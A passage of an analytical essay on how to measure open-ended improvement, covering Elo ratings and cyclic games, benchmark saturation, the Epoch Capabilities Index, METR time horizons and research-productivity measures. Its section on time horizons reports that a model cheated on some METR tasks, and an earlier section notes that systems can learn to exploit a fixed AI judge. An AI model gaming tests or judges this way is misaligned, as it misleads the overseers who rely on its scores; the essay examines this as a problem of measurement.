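Sigaud and colleagues say the main limitation of their own definition is similar, since nothing in the definition implies that performance improves. Other researchers do not clearly separate improvement from novelty. For example, *Open-endedness in synthetic biology* describes open-endedness as the capacity to improve endlessly, produce novelty or increase in complexity, so any one of the three would qualify.

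Hughes and colleagues can reply that the observer's loss determines what is interesting. She could ignore ornaments and predict only how far each aircraft will fly. But a loss measures how wrong her predictions are, not whether the aircraft improve. With squared error, a design that flies 100 kilometres less than she expected surprises her as much as one that flies 100 kilometres more. A workshop whose aircraft keep getting worse could therefore satisfy both conditions.

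The same is true of Hughes and colleagues' alternative definition, which uses compression and defines the loss as the number of bits the observer needs to describe an artifact. Like compression progress, this definition measures what the observer has learned, regardless of how useful the artifacts are.

### Judges and minimal criteria

One way to supply a direction is to ask people which artifacts are interesting. Hughes and colleagues suggest collecting human judgements of novelty and learnability, or using language models as judges, since these models have learned from human writing what people find interesting. Such judgements could filter out the ornaments in practice.

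The judge can also rank artifacts by saying which of two is more valuable. This doesn't require a best artifact, but the judge's preferences must stay consistent and she must be able to understand what she is comparing. The average Go player eventually can't understand the play she is asked to compare. A language model whose training has ended is also a fixed standard, and a system that optimises against it may learn to produce whatever that model rates as interesting.

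Another way is to require each artifact to pass a minimal test. According to Hughes and colleagues, Lisa Soros and Stanley proposed four conditions in 2014 that an evolving system must meet to be open-ended:

1. Individuals must meet a minimal criterion before they can reproduce.
2. The evolution of new individuals must create new ways to meet it.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves how to interact with the world.
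4. The way the system represents individuals must not limit how complex they can become.

The first condition brings back a standard of viability. If an aircraft must take off and land safely before the workshop can copy its design, ornaments that make it too heavy will disappear. But harmless ornaments will remain, and an aircraft that can fly 1,000 kilometres will count for no more than one that can fly ten. A minimal criterion has no optimum because its only grades are pass and fail, so it can detect a loss of viability but not an improvement among things that already pass.

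The second condition partly makes up for this. When faster predators evolve, their prey may need to run faster to survive long enough to reproduce, so the same criterion becomes harder to meet. The prey then improve at running, although their chance of reproducing may be no higher than before.

Hughes and colleagues regard learnability as a generalisation of the minimal criterion. This seems wrong, because an observer can learn as much from a series of crashes as from a series of successful flights.

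### Do fixed purposes saturate?

If every fixed standard eventually leaves no room for improvement, an agent that improves forever will need new standards. *Creativity in Evolution* makes a limited version of this point about artificial evolution, where a predefined fitness measure usually leads the population towards a fixed peak. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) generalises the point to all learning with a fixed purpose.

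In their model, a purpose determines which signals are relevant to the agent. Let P(E) be the best performance at that purpose that an agent could achieve after experience E. They make two assumptions:

1. More experience never hurts, so P(E) ≤ P(E′) if E′ contains E.
2. P is bounded above.

As experience accumulates, P(E) therefore never falls and can't rise past some ceiling, so it approaches a limit. This step is correct, but they assume the bound rather than prove it. They derive both assumptions from Tom Mitchell's definition of machine learning, under which a program learns if its performance at some tasks improves with experience. That definition doesn't imply a bound. As they note, the bound holds automatically if there are only finitely many relevant signals. But in the digit game, the hidden sequence is endless and each further entry doubles the player's reward, so performance has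 no ceiling even though the purpose stays the same.

An agent can keep improving forever even if its performance is bounded. Two examples are the agent whose performance is 1 − 1/t and the insatiable logistic bandit.

Hegelich and colleagues let the agent adopt a new purpose once its performance is within a margin ε of the ceiling. They state that any growing stream of experience reaches this point in finitely many steps, but their assumptions don't imply it. Suppose half of an exam is on French and half on German, and a student only ever studies French. Her score levels off at 50 out of 100, so with a margin of 10, she could never adopt a new purpose. The rule also requires someone to know the ceiling, so it depends on an optimum for each purpose.

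A new purpose must make at least one signal relevant that was not relevant to any earlier purpose. Hegelich and colleagues point out that combining a finite stock of basic purposes with "and", "or" and "not" can't produce new purposes forever. Three basic purposes, for example, divide all signals into at most eight groups, according to which of the three each signal is relevant to. Each new purpose must make at least one more group relevant, so there can be at most eight new purposes in a row.

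To escape this limit, they let the agent's language and axioms grow too. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, leaves some statement neither provable nor refutable. The agent can move to a theory that settles such a statement, but the new theory will leave others open, so the supply of new theories is endless. New vocabulary can also express purposes that the old language couldn't.

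But an agent can settle a question incorrectly. A theory of arithmetic that proves only true statements cannot prove its own consistency. Adding the false axiom that the original theory is inconsistent produces another consistent theory that settles the question, and it meets the formal conditions that Hegelich and colleagues set for such an extension. They say that the process is fallible and that the agent must select among possible extensions, but selecting well again requires a standard.

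Their rule for new purposes has the same weakness as novelty. An agent that has learned chemistry could next decide to count the cracks in pavements, which would satisfy the rule because the cracks were irrelevant to every earlier purpose. Even if the agent then forgot its chemistry, the change would still count as an extension. To call the change an improvement, someone has to compare the chemist with the crack counter by a standard that applies to both.

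The proposal also includes a purpose meant to last, which is to construct new purposes whenever the current ones saturate. Performance at this purpose has no upper bound if we measure it by the number of purposes constructed. The design therefore relies on a fixed purpose that does not saturate, even though it is supposed to free agents from fixed purposes.

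## Scales for learning agents that have no top score

An agent can keep improving at a skill after it reaches the maximum score on a test of that skill. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports a best score of about 5% at the launch in July 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved 13% of the problems, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38%. OpenAI paid for the test and could see 28 of the 48 problems then in use. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the problems that OpenAI could not see, so advance access doesn't explain its score. By September 2026, Epoch had corrected errors in the set, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new version.

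OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the test as saturated, meaning the best systems score too high for it to separate them. Astra missed about one problem in 40, so a later model that could also solve far harder problems could score at most 2.4 percentage points higher.

A top score also doesn't show how much the result depends on the test. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit software weaknesses. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored only 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities.

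Percentage scores can also mislead well below 100%. A model that goes from 50% to 59% makes 18% fewer errors, while one that goes from 90% to 99% makes 90% fewer. Both gain nine points, but the percentages don't show whether they improved by the same amount.

### What a number can support

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by which changes to their numbers leave their meaning intact. An ordinal scale gives only order. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity, but the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as length in metres, also has a zero that means none of the quantity.

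| Scale | Permitted relabelling | "Better" | "Improving faster" | "Twice as good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keeps the order | Yes | No | No |
| Interval | A new zero and a new unit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ratio | A new unit | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose an agent scores 100, 110 and 130 in three successive years. If only the order of the scores matters, we could relabel them as 100, 110 and 120, and the second gain would no longer be larger than the first. On an interval scale, we could move the zero and change the unit to get 0, 20 and 60. The second gain is still twice the first, but the last score is now three times the middle one instead of 1.18 times, so ratios of scores are meaningless on this scale.

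None of these scales needs a maximum. The type of scale also depends on what we use the number to measure. A model that solves 40% of a list of mathematics problems solves twice as many as one that solves 20%, but it isn't necessarily twice as good at mathematics.

### Ratings from contests

Chess players use a scale without a top that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

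E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. After a game in which A scores S, A's new rating is

R_A + K(S − E),

where K sets how far one game can move a rating. Suppose A has a rating of 1,500, B has 1,700 and K is 20. A's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^0.5), or 0.24. If A wins, its rating rises by 20 × 0.76, or about 15 points, and B's falls by the same amount. If A loses, it drops only 5 points, because the formula predicted a loss.

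On the Elo scale, a 400-point lead always means odds of ten to one, and an 800-point lead means a hundred to one, so a player can in principle always rise higher. Adding 1,000 to every rating would not change any prediction. Elo ratings are therefore an interval scale if the formula fits the results. They justify saying that one agent is better than another or is improving faster, but not that it is twice as good.

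We can test whether the formula fits. If A leads B by 200 points and B leads C by 200, A should score 76% against B and 91% against C, and B should score 76% against C. If A scores only 76% against C, no set of ratings can match all three results.

A game can have a best way to play even if its rating scale has no top. Two perfect checkers players always draw, so neither can get ahead of the other. A perfect player's rating depends on how often its opponents make mistakes, and stops rising if they become perfect too.

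Large leads are also hard to measure. A player 800 rating points ahead loses the equivalent of about ten games in 1,000, so a few lucky results for the opponent can shift the estimate noticeably. A reliable comparison of a strong program with a weak one requires games against programs of intermediate strength.

### Progress in a circle

Ratings can go wrong when agents beat one another in a circle. Consider a version of rock, paper, scissors in which chance reverses a quarter of the wins. A developer starts with a program that always plays rock, then replaces it with one that always plays paper, then one that always plays scissors, and finally one that always plays rock again. Each new version beats the one before it 75% of the time. If the developer rates each version only from games against its predecessor, the rating rises by 191 points each time. The fourth version is identical to the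 first, but its rating is 573 points higher, which implies that it should win 96% of games between them.

Ratings can hide progress in the same game. Suppose the pool of opponents contains equal numbers of rock, paper and scissors players. An agent that always plays rock scores 50% on average. If it learns to choose its move at random, it still averages 50%, so its rating doesn't change. But it used to lose every game against a paper player, and now it averages 50% against any opponent.

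*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) analyses this problem for games between two agents, v and w. Let φ(v, w) measure how well v does against w, with φ(w, v) = −φ(v, w). A game is transitive if there is a rating f such that φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w) for every pair. It is cyclic if every agent's average result against the whole population is zero. The paper proves that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one.

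Suppose A beats B by three goals, B beats C by three, and A and C draw. If we rate each team by its average margin against all three teams, counting zero for a match against itself, A gets 1, B gets 0 and C gets −1. The differences between these ratings give the transitive part of the results, and the rest is cyclic.

| Match | Actual margin | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
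| B against C | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| A against C | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The ratings put A two goals ahead of C, although the two teams draw. They also depend on which other teams are in the pool. If a second team identical to C joins, A and B both average 0.75, so B catches up with A without playing any better. Luke Marris and colleagues' *Deviation Ratings* (2025) avoids this by using a rating that stays the same when someone adds copies of an agent.

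Balduzzi and colleagues propose measuring a population of agents. Two teams play each other, and each chooses which member to send, possibly at random. A team's score is its average result when both teams choose as well as they can. Suppose a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the rules of rock-paper-scissors always decide the result, and the opposing team has a rock player, a paper player and a scissors player. A team with only a rock player scores −1. If it adds a paper player and sends that player two times out of three, it scores −1/3. If it also adds a scissors player, it scores 0.

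Adding a member can never lower this score, because the team can leave the new member out, and adding a copy never raises it. A developer who built rock, paper, scissors and then rock again could therefore count paper and scissors as progress, but not the second rock player. The score fixes the comparison by rating teams instead of individual players, so a team can improve even if none of its members does. It also depends on knowing the right opponents, since someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is simply better.

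Self-play, which trains agents only against their latest version, works when getting better against that version also means getting better overall. In a cyclic game, agents can cycle through the same strategies forever without improving overall. Balduzzi and colleagues tested an alternative on Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide limited forces among several battlefields. Their method trained agents to do better against opponents they could already beat and to ignore their own weaknesses. It produced much stronger populations than self-play did.

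Most real games mix both parts. *A-PSRO* (2023) describes earlier work that compared the structure of such games to a spinning top, with strength along its axis and cycles around it. In these games, a rating can be accurate about large differences in strength but misleading about players of similar strength.

### Percentiles over endless tasks

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) addresses a related problem in XLand, DeepMind's simulated world that can generate a vast range of games and tasks. The researchers normalise an agent's score on each task by dividing it by a reference score from the agents trained so far, then take percentiles of the results across tasks. One agent is better than another if its score is at least as high at every chosen percentile and higher at one or more.

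For example, if one agent scores 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 on three tasks and another scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9, the sorted scores are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 for the first agent and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 for the second. The second agent is better by this rule, although neither dominates the other task by task. The rule highlights an agent's worst tasks, but it treats all tasks as interchangeable, so a gain at hide-and-seek would make up for an equal loss at navigation.

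The researchers updated the references as new generations of agents improved. This leaves room on the scale for further improvement, but an agent's score can then fall even if the agent hasn't changed. A raw score of 6 becomes 0.75 when the reference is 8, but 0.5 when the reference is 12. To compare two generations, the researchers have to score both against the same references. Even then, the percentiles can show only that one agent is better than another, not by how much, and they leave some pairs unranked, because the rule doesn't make a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 equal to one from 0.7 to 0.8.

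### Linking old tests to new ones

When one test saturates, researchers usually switch to a harder one, and the old and new scores are not comparable. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join the tests together with the model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They give each AI model m a capability C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The predicted score is

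score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

For example, suppose every slope is 1. An old model scores 88% on an easy test and 50% on a medium one. A new model scores 88% on the medium test and 50% on a hard one. Since σ(2) is 0.88, the old model's capability is 2 above the easy test's difficulty and equal to the medium test's. The new model's capability is 2 above the medium test's difficulty, so it is 2 units ahead of the old model, even though the medium test is the only one both models took. Two models can be compared even if they share no tests, as long as a chain of other models and tests connects them.

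Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities of 179 models and the difficulties and slopes of 38 benchmarks from 1,324 scores. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty fits the scores equally well, as does halving them all and doubling the slopes, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The ratio between them is 1.66, but it would be 1.09 if the zero were ten units lower, so it doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 1.66 times as capable.

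The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a different zero and unit. Epoch's tables give GPT-4 125.8 points and GPT-5 150, so a difference of 10 points corresponds to about 0.43 units on the scale of Ho and colleagues. That difference raises a score of 50% to about 61% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and to about 79% on one with a slope of 3. A 10-point gain therefore multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor, which depends on the benchmark's slope.

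If the statistical model is right, the index is an interval scale. It can show that one agent is better than another or improving faster, but not that it is twice as good. The main assumption is that a single number can describe an AI model's capability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is not strictly true. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. A model trained mainly for coding would rise on the index if Epoch added more coding tests, even though the model had not changed.

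Although the scale has no top, the tests used to build it have maximum scores. If a model scored 100% on every test, the formula would fit its scores best with an infinite capability value. The fitting method prevents this by penalising large values, so the model would get a finite value that partly reflects the size of the penalty. Most models score close to zero on the hardest tests, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these tests.

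Estimates of how much faster agents are improving can depend on the line fitted to their scores. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined a similar index inside Anthropic and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph and found that the data also fitted a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before.

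The two readings may hardly differ at first. Suppose an index used to rise by 15 points a year. If it starts rising by 29 points a year, it gains 29 points after one year and 87 after three. If it instead jumps by 5 points once and then rises by 24 a year, it also gains 29 points after one year, but only 77 after three. Both readings include some acceleration, so the claim that Anthropic's models are improving faster is more secure than any particular estimate of how much faster. But METR also warned that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow and that the index covers only tasks that are easy to check. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the result.

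### Difficulty in human time

METR's best-known scale uses a familiar unit, time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The researchers combined 66 short tasks with two existing collections of longer ones, HCAST and RE-Bench. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the short tasks took people between one and 30 seconds, so even very early models could do some of them.

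METR first times people with relevant expertise on each task. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, according to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the paper. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. People who gave up or ran out of time don't affect this figure, so a task that most people fail can look shorter than it is.

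METR then runs the model on every task and fits an S-shaped curve to its results. For a task of length t, the predicted chance of success is

σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)),

where h is the horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 0.6, the model succeeds on 65% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. We can read off the horizon for any other success rate from the same curve. For 80%, it is only 24 minutes. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is an arbitrary and low standard, and this example shows how much it matters. A customer who needs a program to work almost every time should not rely on the 50% figure.

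### A long ruler with few marks

A time horizon measured in hours has no upper limit, but any collection of tasks used to measure it has a longest task. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR needs some tasks that a model can do and others that it can't. If the model solves nearly everything, METR can tell that its horizon is long but not whether it is 30 hours or 300. This is why METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from five to 66 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recounts that METR could only report "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Only five of the 228 tasks in the collection were that long.

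The human times for long tasks are also uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used measured times for only five of its 31 long tasks and estimates for the others. Paying experts for several weeks-long attempts at each task would be expensive, so the top of the scale depends on what evaluators can afford to measure.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no CoT time horizon*, an independent test, uses 37 sets of questions that models must answer without writing out their reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, and the curve no longer fitted well. To get a rough estimate despite this ceiling, the paper adds ten imaginary sets of longer questions, with guessed scores for Astra. The estimate therefore depends partly on how accurate those guesses are.

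Cheating can distort the result as much as a shortage of long tasks. In June 2026, METR could not give a robust horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its estimates were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours, depending on how it treated runs in which the model cheated. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, cheats in four and succeeds in four of the other six. Its success rate is 40% if cheats count as failures, 67% if we leave them out and 80% if they count as successes. With β at 0.6, raising the success rate from 40% to 80% on tasks of a given length makes the horizon about eight times longer.

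On 20 November 2026, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports results from an extended collection of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The new collection also includes tasks that require judgement. Models did less well on these, and a single figure in hours would hide that difference. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

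### Whether twice the time is twice the skill

The horizon is a ratio scale for task length, because time has a true zero. A model with an eight-hour horizon can complete tasks twice as long as a model with a four-hour horizon can, at the same success rate. But it may not be twice as good at programming, just as a person who can lift twice as much weight may not be twice as good at weightlifting.

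Whether an agent's improvement is speeding up can depend on whether we measure its time horizon in hours or in doublings. If the horizon goes from one hour to two, four and eight in successive years, it gains more hours each year but still doubles only once a year. METR uses doublings, which makes sense if each doubling is about equally hard to achieve.

Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, but Fithian estimated the shape of the curve from the data. It was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people much longer are hardly any harder for AI, and close to straight elsewhere. Raising a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to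 five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This affects comparisons between periods. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, compared with 3.6 months in the latest update. Models crossed the easy stretch during the earlier period, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 50 minutes by early 2025. The easy stretch would have made the earlier growth look faster, so it cannot explain the later acceleration, though changes in the collection of tasks still could. With Fithian's correction, the scale supports the claim that models are improving faster on the kinds of task it covers, but his results give no reason to think it supports the claim that one model is twice as good as another.

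Those kinds of task are narrow. METR itself lists several ways they differ from ordinary work: a computer can score every task automatically, the model doesn't have to deal with other agents, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, uses these differences to argue that the scale has little practical meaning. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 to 41 times longer than those OpenAI and Google report from their own work. This is a strong objection to using the horizon to predict when AI will do a job. It is a weaker objection to using it to rank models, because a model can be better than its predecessor at both benchmark tasks and real work even if neither model does nearly as well at real work.

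METR has also tried a scale in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. AI is the better buy on smaller budgets and people are on larger ones. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Competitors had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps, and a further 1% speed-up took about $2,500 of human work. Six AI systems had horizons between $0 and $3,300. The contest has no top score, since someone can always try to shorten the remaining time. A program that trains in half the time is twice as fast, but a horizon of $2,000 is not twice as good as one of $1,000, because the first thousand dollars may buy easy improvements and the second only hard ones.

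### Theoretical scales without a top

A mathematical definition can include an endless supply of harder tasks, whereas a collection of tasks always runs out. Bill Hibbard proposed a measure based on such a definition in 2011, and he and Samuel Alexander later generalised it. In each round, a predictor and an evader each choose 0 or 1. The predictor wins the round if the choices match, and the evader wins if they differ. The predictor defeats the evader if it wins every round from some point on. Its intelligence depends on which evaders it can defeat, as measured by how fast their running times grow as the game goes on.

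There is no best computable predictor, for two reasons:

1. For any computable time limit, such as n² steps in round n, some predictor defeats every evader that keeps within it. The predictor goes through a list of all programs, stops any that exceed the limit and counts their choice as 0. In each round, it copies the first program that fits everything the evader has done so far. Each loss rules out at least one program, so the predictor loses only finitely many rounds before it reaches one that always matches.
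2. For any computable predictor, some evader wins every round. It runs a copy of the predictor and chooses the opposite. This takes more time than the predictor itself uses, so the evader lies beyond the limit that the predictor can handle.

A longer time limit therefore always allows a stronger predictor. A predictor that defeats all evaders with running times up to n³ is better than one limited to n², but it is not in any sense one and a half times as good. Hibbard turned growth rates into whole numbers using a fixed list of functions, and a different list would give different numbers. Alexander and Hibbard regard this step as somewhat arbitrary and also consider sorting predictors into classes of growth rates. Some of these classes cannot be compared. For example, a running time that alternates between n and n³ stays neither above nor below n².

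The measure can therefore rank some pairs of agents, but it cannot show that one agent is improving faster than another or is twice as good. Like asymptotic optimality, it is unaffected by any finite number of early failures.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) ranks every pair of agents by treating environments as voters. Majority voting can produce cycles, so the paper instead uses an ultrafilter, a rule that designates certain sets of environments as decisive. One agent ranks above another if it does better on a decisive set. Of any set and its complement, exactly one is decisive, and the overlap of two decisive sets is always decisive. If B does better than A on one decisive set, and C does better than B on another, then C does better than A on their overlap, so cycles are impossible. With finitely many environments, however, every such rule makes the ranking depend on a single environment.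 With infinitely many, mathematicians can prove that other rules exist but cannot write one down. The resulting scale is complete and has no top, but nobody can use it to compare two actual agents.

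## Measuring progress in research

Nobody can test a research field against a list of correct answers, because researchers haven't found those answers yet. Physicists can't say what percentage of physics they have finished, because they don't know how much is left to discover. Researchers can still measure progress from records of what went into the research, what was done and what came out, but a field can look productive by one of these records and stagnant by another.

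### Growth per researcher

Economists measure research productivity by dividing the growth of a technology by the effort behind it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define it as

research productivity = (growth rate of A) / S,

where A is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and S is the effective number of researchers. To find S, they divide research spending by the average income of men with at least a bachelor's degree. If that income is $100,000, a laboratory that spends $10 million on staff and equipment has 100 effective researchers. The formula doesn't refer to a finished technology, since growth compares each year's level only with the level before it.

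Bloom and colleagues' best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They treat this growth rate, 35% a year compounded continuously, as constant from 1971 to 2014. Over the same period, the effective number of researchers (S) at the main chip firms and their equipment suppliers rose 18-fold. If S was 1 in 1971, research productivity, which is the growth rate divided by S, fell from 0.35 to 0.35/18, or about 0.019, an average decline of 6.8% a year. The version they published in 2020 gives the same 18-fold increase.

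The decline is large in every version of the calculation, but its size depends on whose spending counts. If each firm's spending counts only in proportion to the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, productivity fell by a factor of 8. If only Intel's spending counts, it fell by a factor of 347, but Intel did 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects Intel's growth as a company. The calculation also assumes that twice as many researchers should produce twice as many ideas. If researchers duplicate some of one another's work, so that output depends on S^0.75, the factor of 18 shrinks to about 9.

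Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity across the US economy has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, mostly because research effort rose 23-fold. This is evidence against the objection that each technology may run into diminishing returns while the economy keeps inventing new ones, because economy-wide productivity should then hold steady. According to the blog Nintil, a 2020 follow-up by Böeing and Hünermund applied the same method outside the United States and also found a decline.

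### Which output to count

The choice of output measure is harder to defend. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to treating exponential growth as the normal case. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense as they were in the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first one did. On this view, we should expect the next doubling to take many more researchers.

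Research output can also be measured by the number of transistors added to a chip each year instead of the growth rate. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, both the total and the number added per year would have grown by a factor of about 3 million between 1971 and 2014. The number of researchers rose 18-fold over the same period, so each researcher in 2014 would have added about 165,000 times as many transistors as one in 1971. Productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18 if output is the growth rate, but rose by a factor of about 165,000 if output is the number of transistors added.

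Bloom and colleagues concede that their unit is a convenient definition, and that a more accurate title would be about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. They chose the unit because many economic models assume that a constant number of researchers can improve a technology by a constant percentage each year. The Moore's law data refute that assumption, even though the unit was chosen for convenience. But the data don't show that researchers have become worse at their work or that a new idea is worth less. Showing that would require knowing what a doubling is worth to the people who use the chips.

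Falling research productivity is also compatible with steady improvement. Chips improved by the same percentage each year throughout the period, and the measure shows only that this improvement required more and more research. Research productivity is a ratio of a result to an input, and it measures progress-from, because its only baseline is the technology's past.

### How much computing a better method saves

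AI researchers often measure progress by how much less compute a new method needs to match an old one's performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the compute-equivalent gain as f(C), where the old method uses compute C and the new one reaches the same performance with C/f(C).

Suppose that with C units of computing, the old method has an error of 1/C^(1/3) and the new one has an error of 1/C^(1/2).

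| Error to reach | Old method needs | New method needs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The new method is ten times as efficient as the old one in a small project and a thousand times as efficient in a large one. If a laboratory adopts it and then buys 100 times as much computing power, the efficiency gain over the old method rises tenfold, even though nobody has had a new idea.

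Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern in language models. They compared LSTMs, an older type of neural network, with Transformers, the type behind today's systems. At the weakest performance level they report, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to do equally well. At a better level it needed 29 times as much, and they extrapolate a factor of 77 at the scale of 2017's large models. Most of the smaller inventions they tested, such as new ways of encoding word positions, each saved less than half the computing, and the saving did not grow with scale. These savings also overlapped, so the methods together gave a total gain of 7.9 rather than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

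Because the gain depends on scale, the yearly rate of progress depends on the method chosen as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers that all use the same improvement, a mixture of experts, and differ only in training compute. Their efficiency seems to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it is always about twice that of ordinary Transformers, so the growth rate relative to those is zero. A forecaster could correctly predict endless exponential progress relative to the LSTM without predicting any improvement on the methods in use today.

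The gain may not exist if the new method does something the old one can't. For example, if the old method's error could never fall below 0.05, no amount of computing would let it match an error of 0.01. The measure works best when both methods can reach the same result and differ only in how much computing they need.

### Why estimates of algorithmic progress disagree

Published estimates of the yearly gain in AI's algorithmic efficiency differ by more than a factor of 20. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and others, 2024) put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at a factor of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of 3,360 of that by extrapolating their experiments to 2023 training budgets. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues, who built the capability scale that links many benchmarks, estimated that the computing needed for a given capability falls by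 a factor of about 6 a year, with a range from 1 to 50. That month, MIRI's Technical Governance Team estimated a yearly factor of 16 to 60.

| Estimate | Gain in one year | Gain in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 9 |
| Anson Ho and others (2024) | 2.8 | 23 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 216 |
| MIRI team, low | 16 | 4,096 |
| MIRI team, high | 60 | 216,000 |

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Gundlach and colleagues study how well models predict text, and their analysis ends in 2023. It leaves out later techniques, such as training models to reason at length before answering. They cite another estimate that equates this technique with a tenfold increase in training computing. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, says that progress may be faster at reducing the resources needed for existing capabilities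 than at creating new ones. The rate at which a known result comes to need fewer resources therefore shouldn't be used to predict how quickly the best systems will improve.

The calculations also rest on an assumption about scale. Ho and colleagues describe capability at a given time by a straight line,

capability = k × log(computing) + b,

and treat better algorithms as raising b. If k is 1 and b rises by 1.8 in a year, the same capability needs e^1.8, or about 6, times less computing, whatever the budget. They acknowledge that better algorithms might raise k instead. The saving would then be larger for some budgets than for others, and a single yearly figure would be misleading. They leave it to future work to measure this.

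Forecasts that multiply such figures together can go wrong. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) combines hardware that improves 1.5-fold a year, investment that grows 2.5-fold and algorithms that improve 3-fold, and rounds the product of 11.25 down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". With the sixfold estimate, the product would be 22.5. The threefold figure comes partly from work on image recognition, but one of the cited studies found a 44-fold gain between 2012 and 2019, which is only about 1.7-fold a year. And if the gain from algorithms depends on how much computing is available, the factors aren't independent, and multiplying them counts growth in computing twice, once as investment and again as part of the improvement in algorithms.

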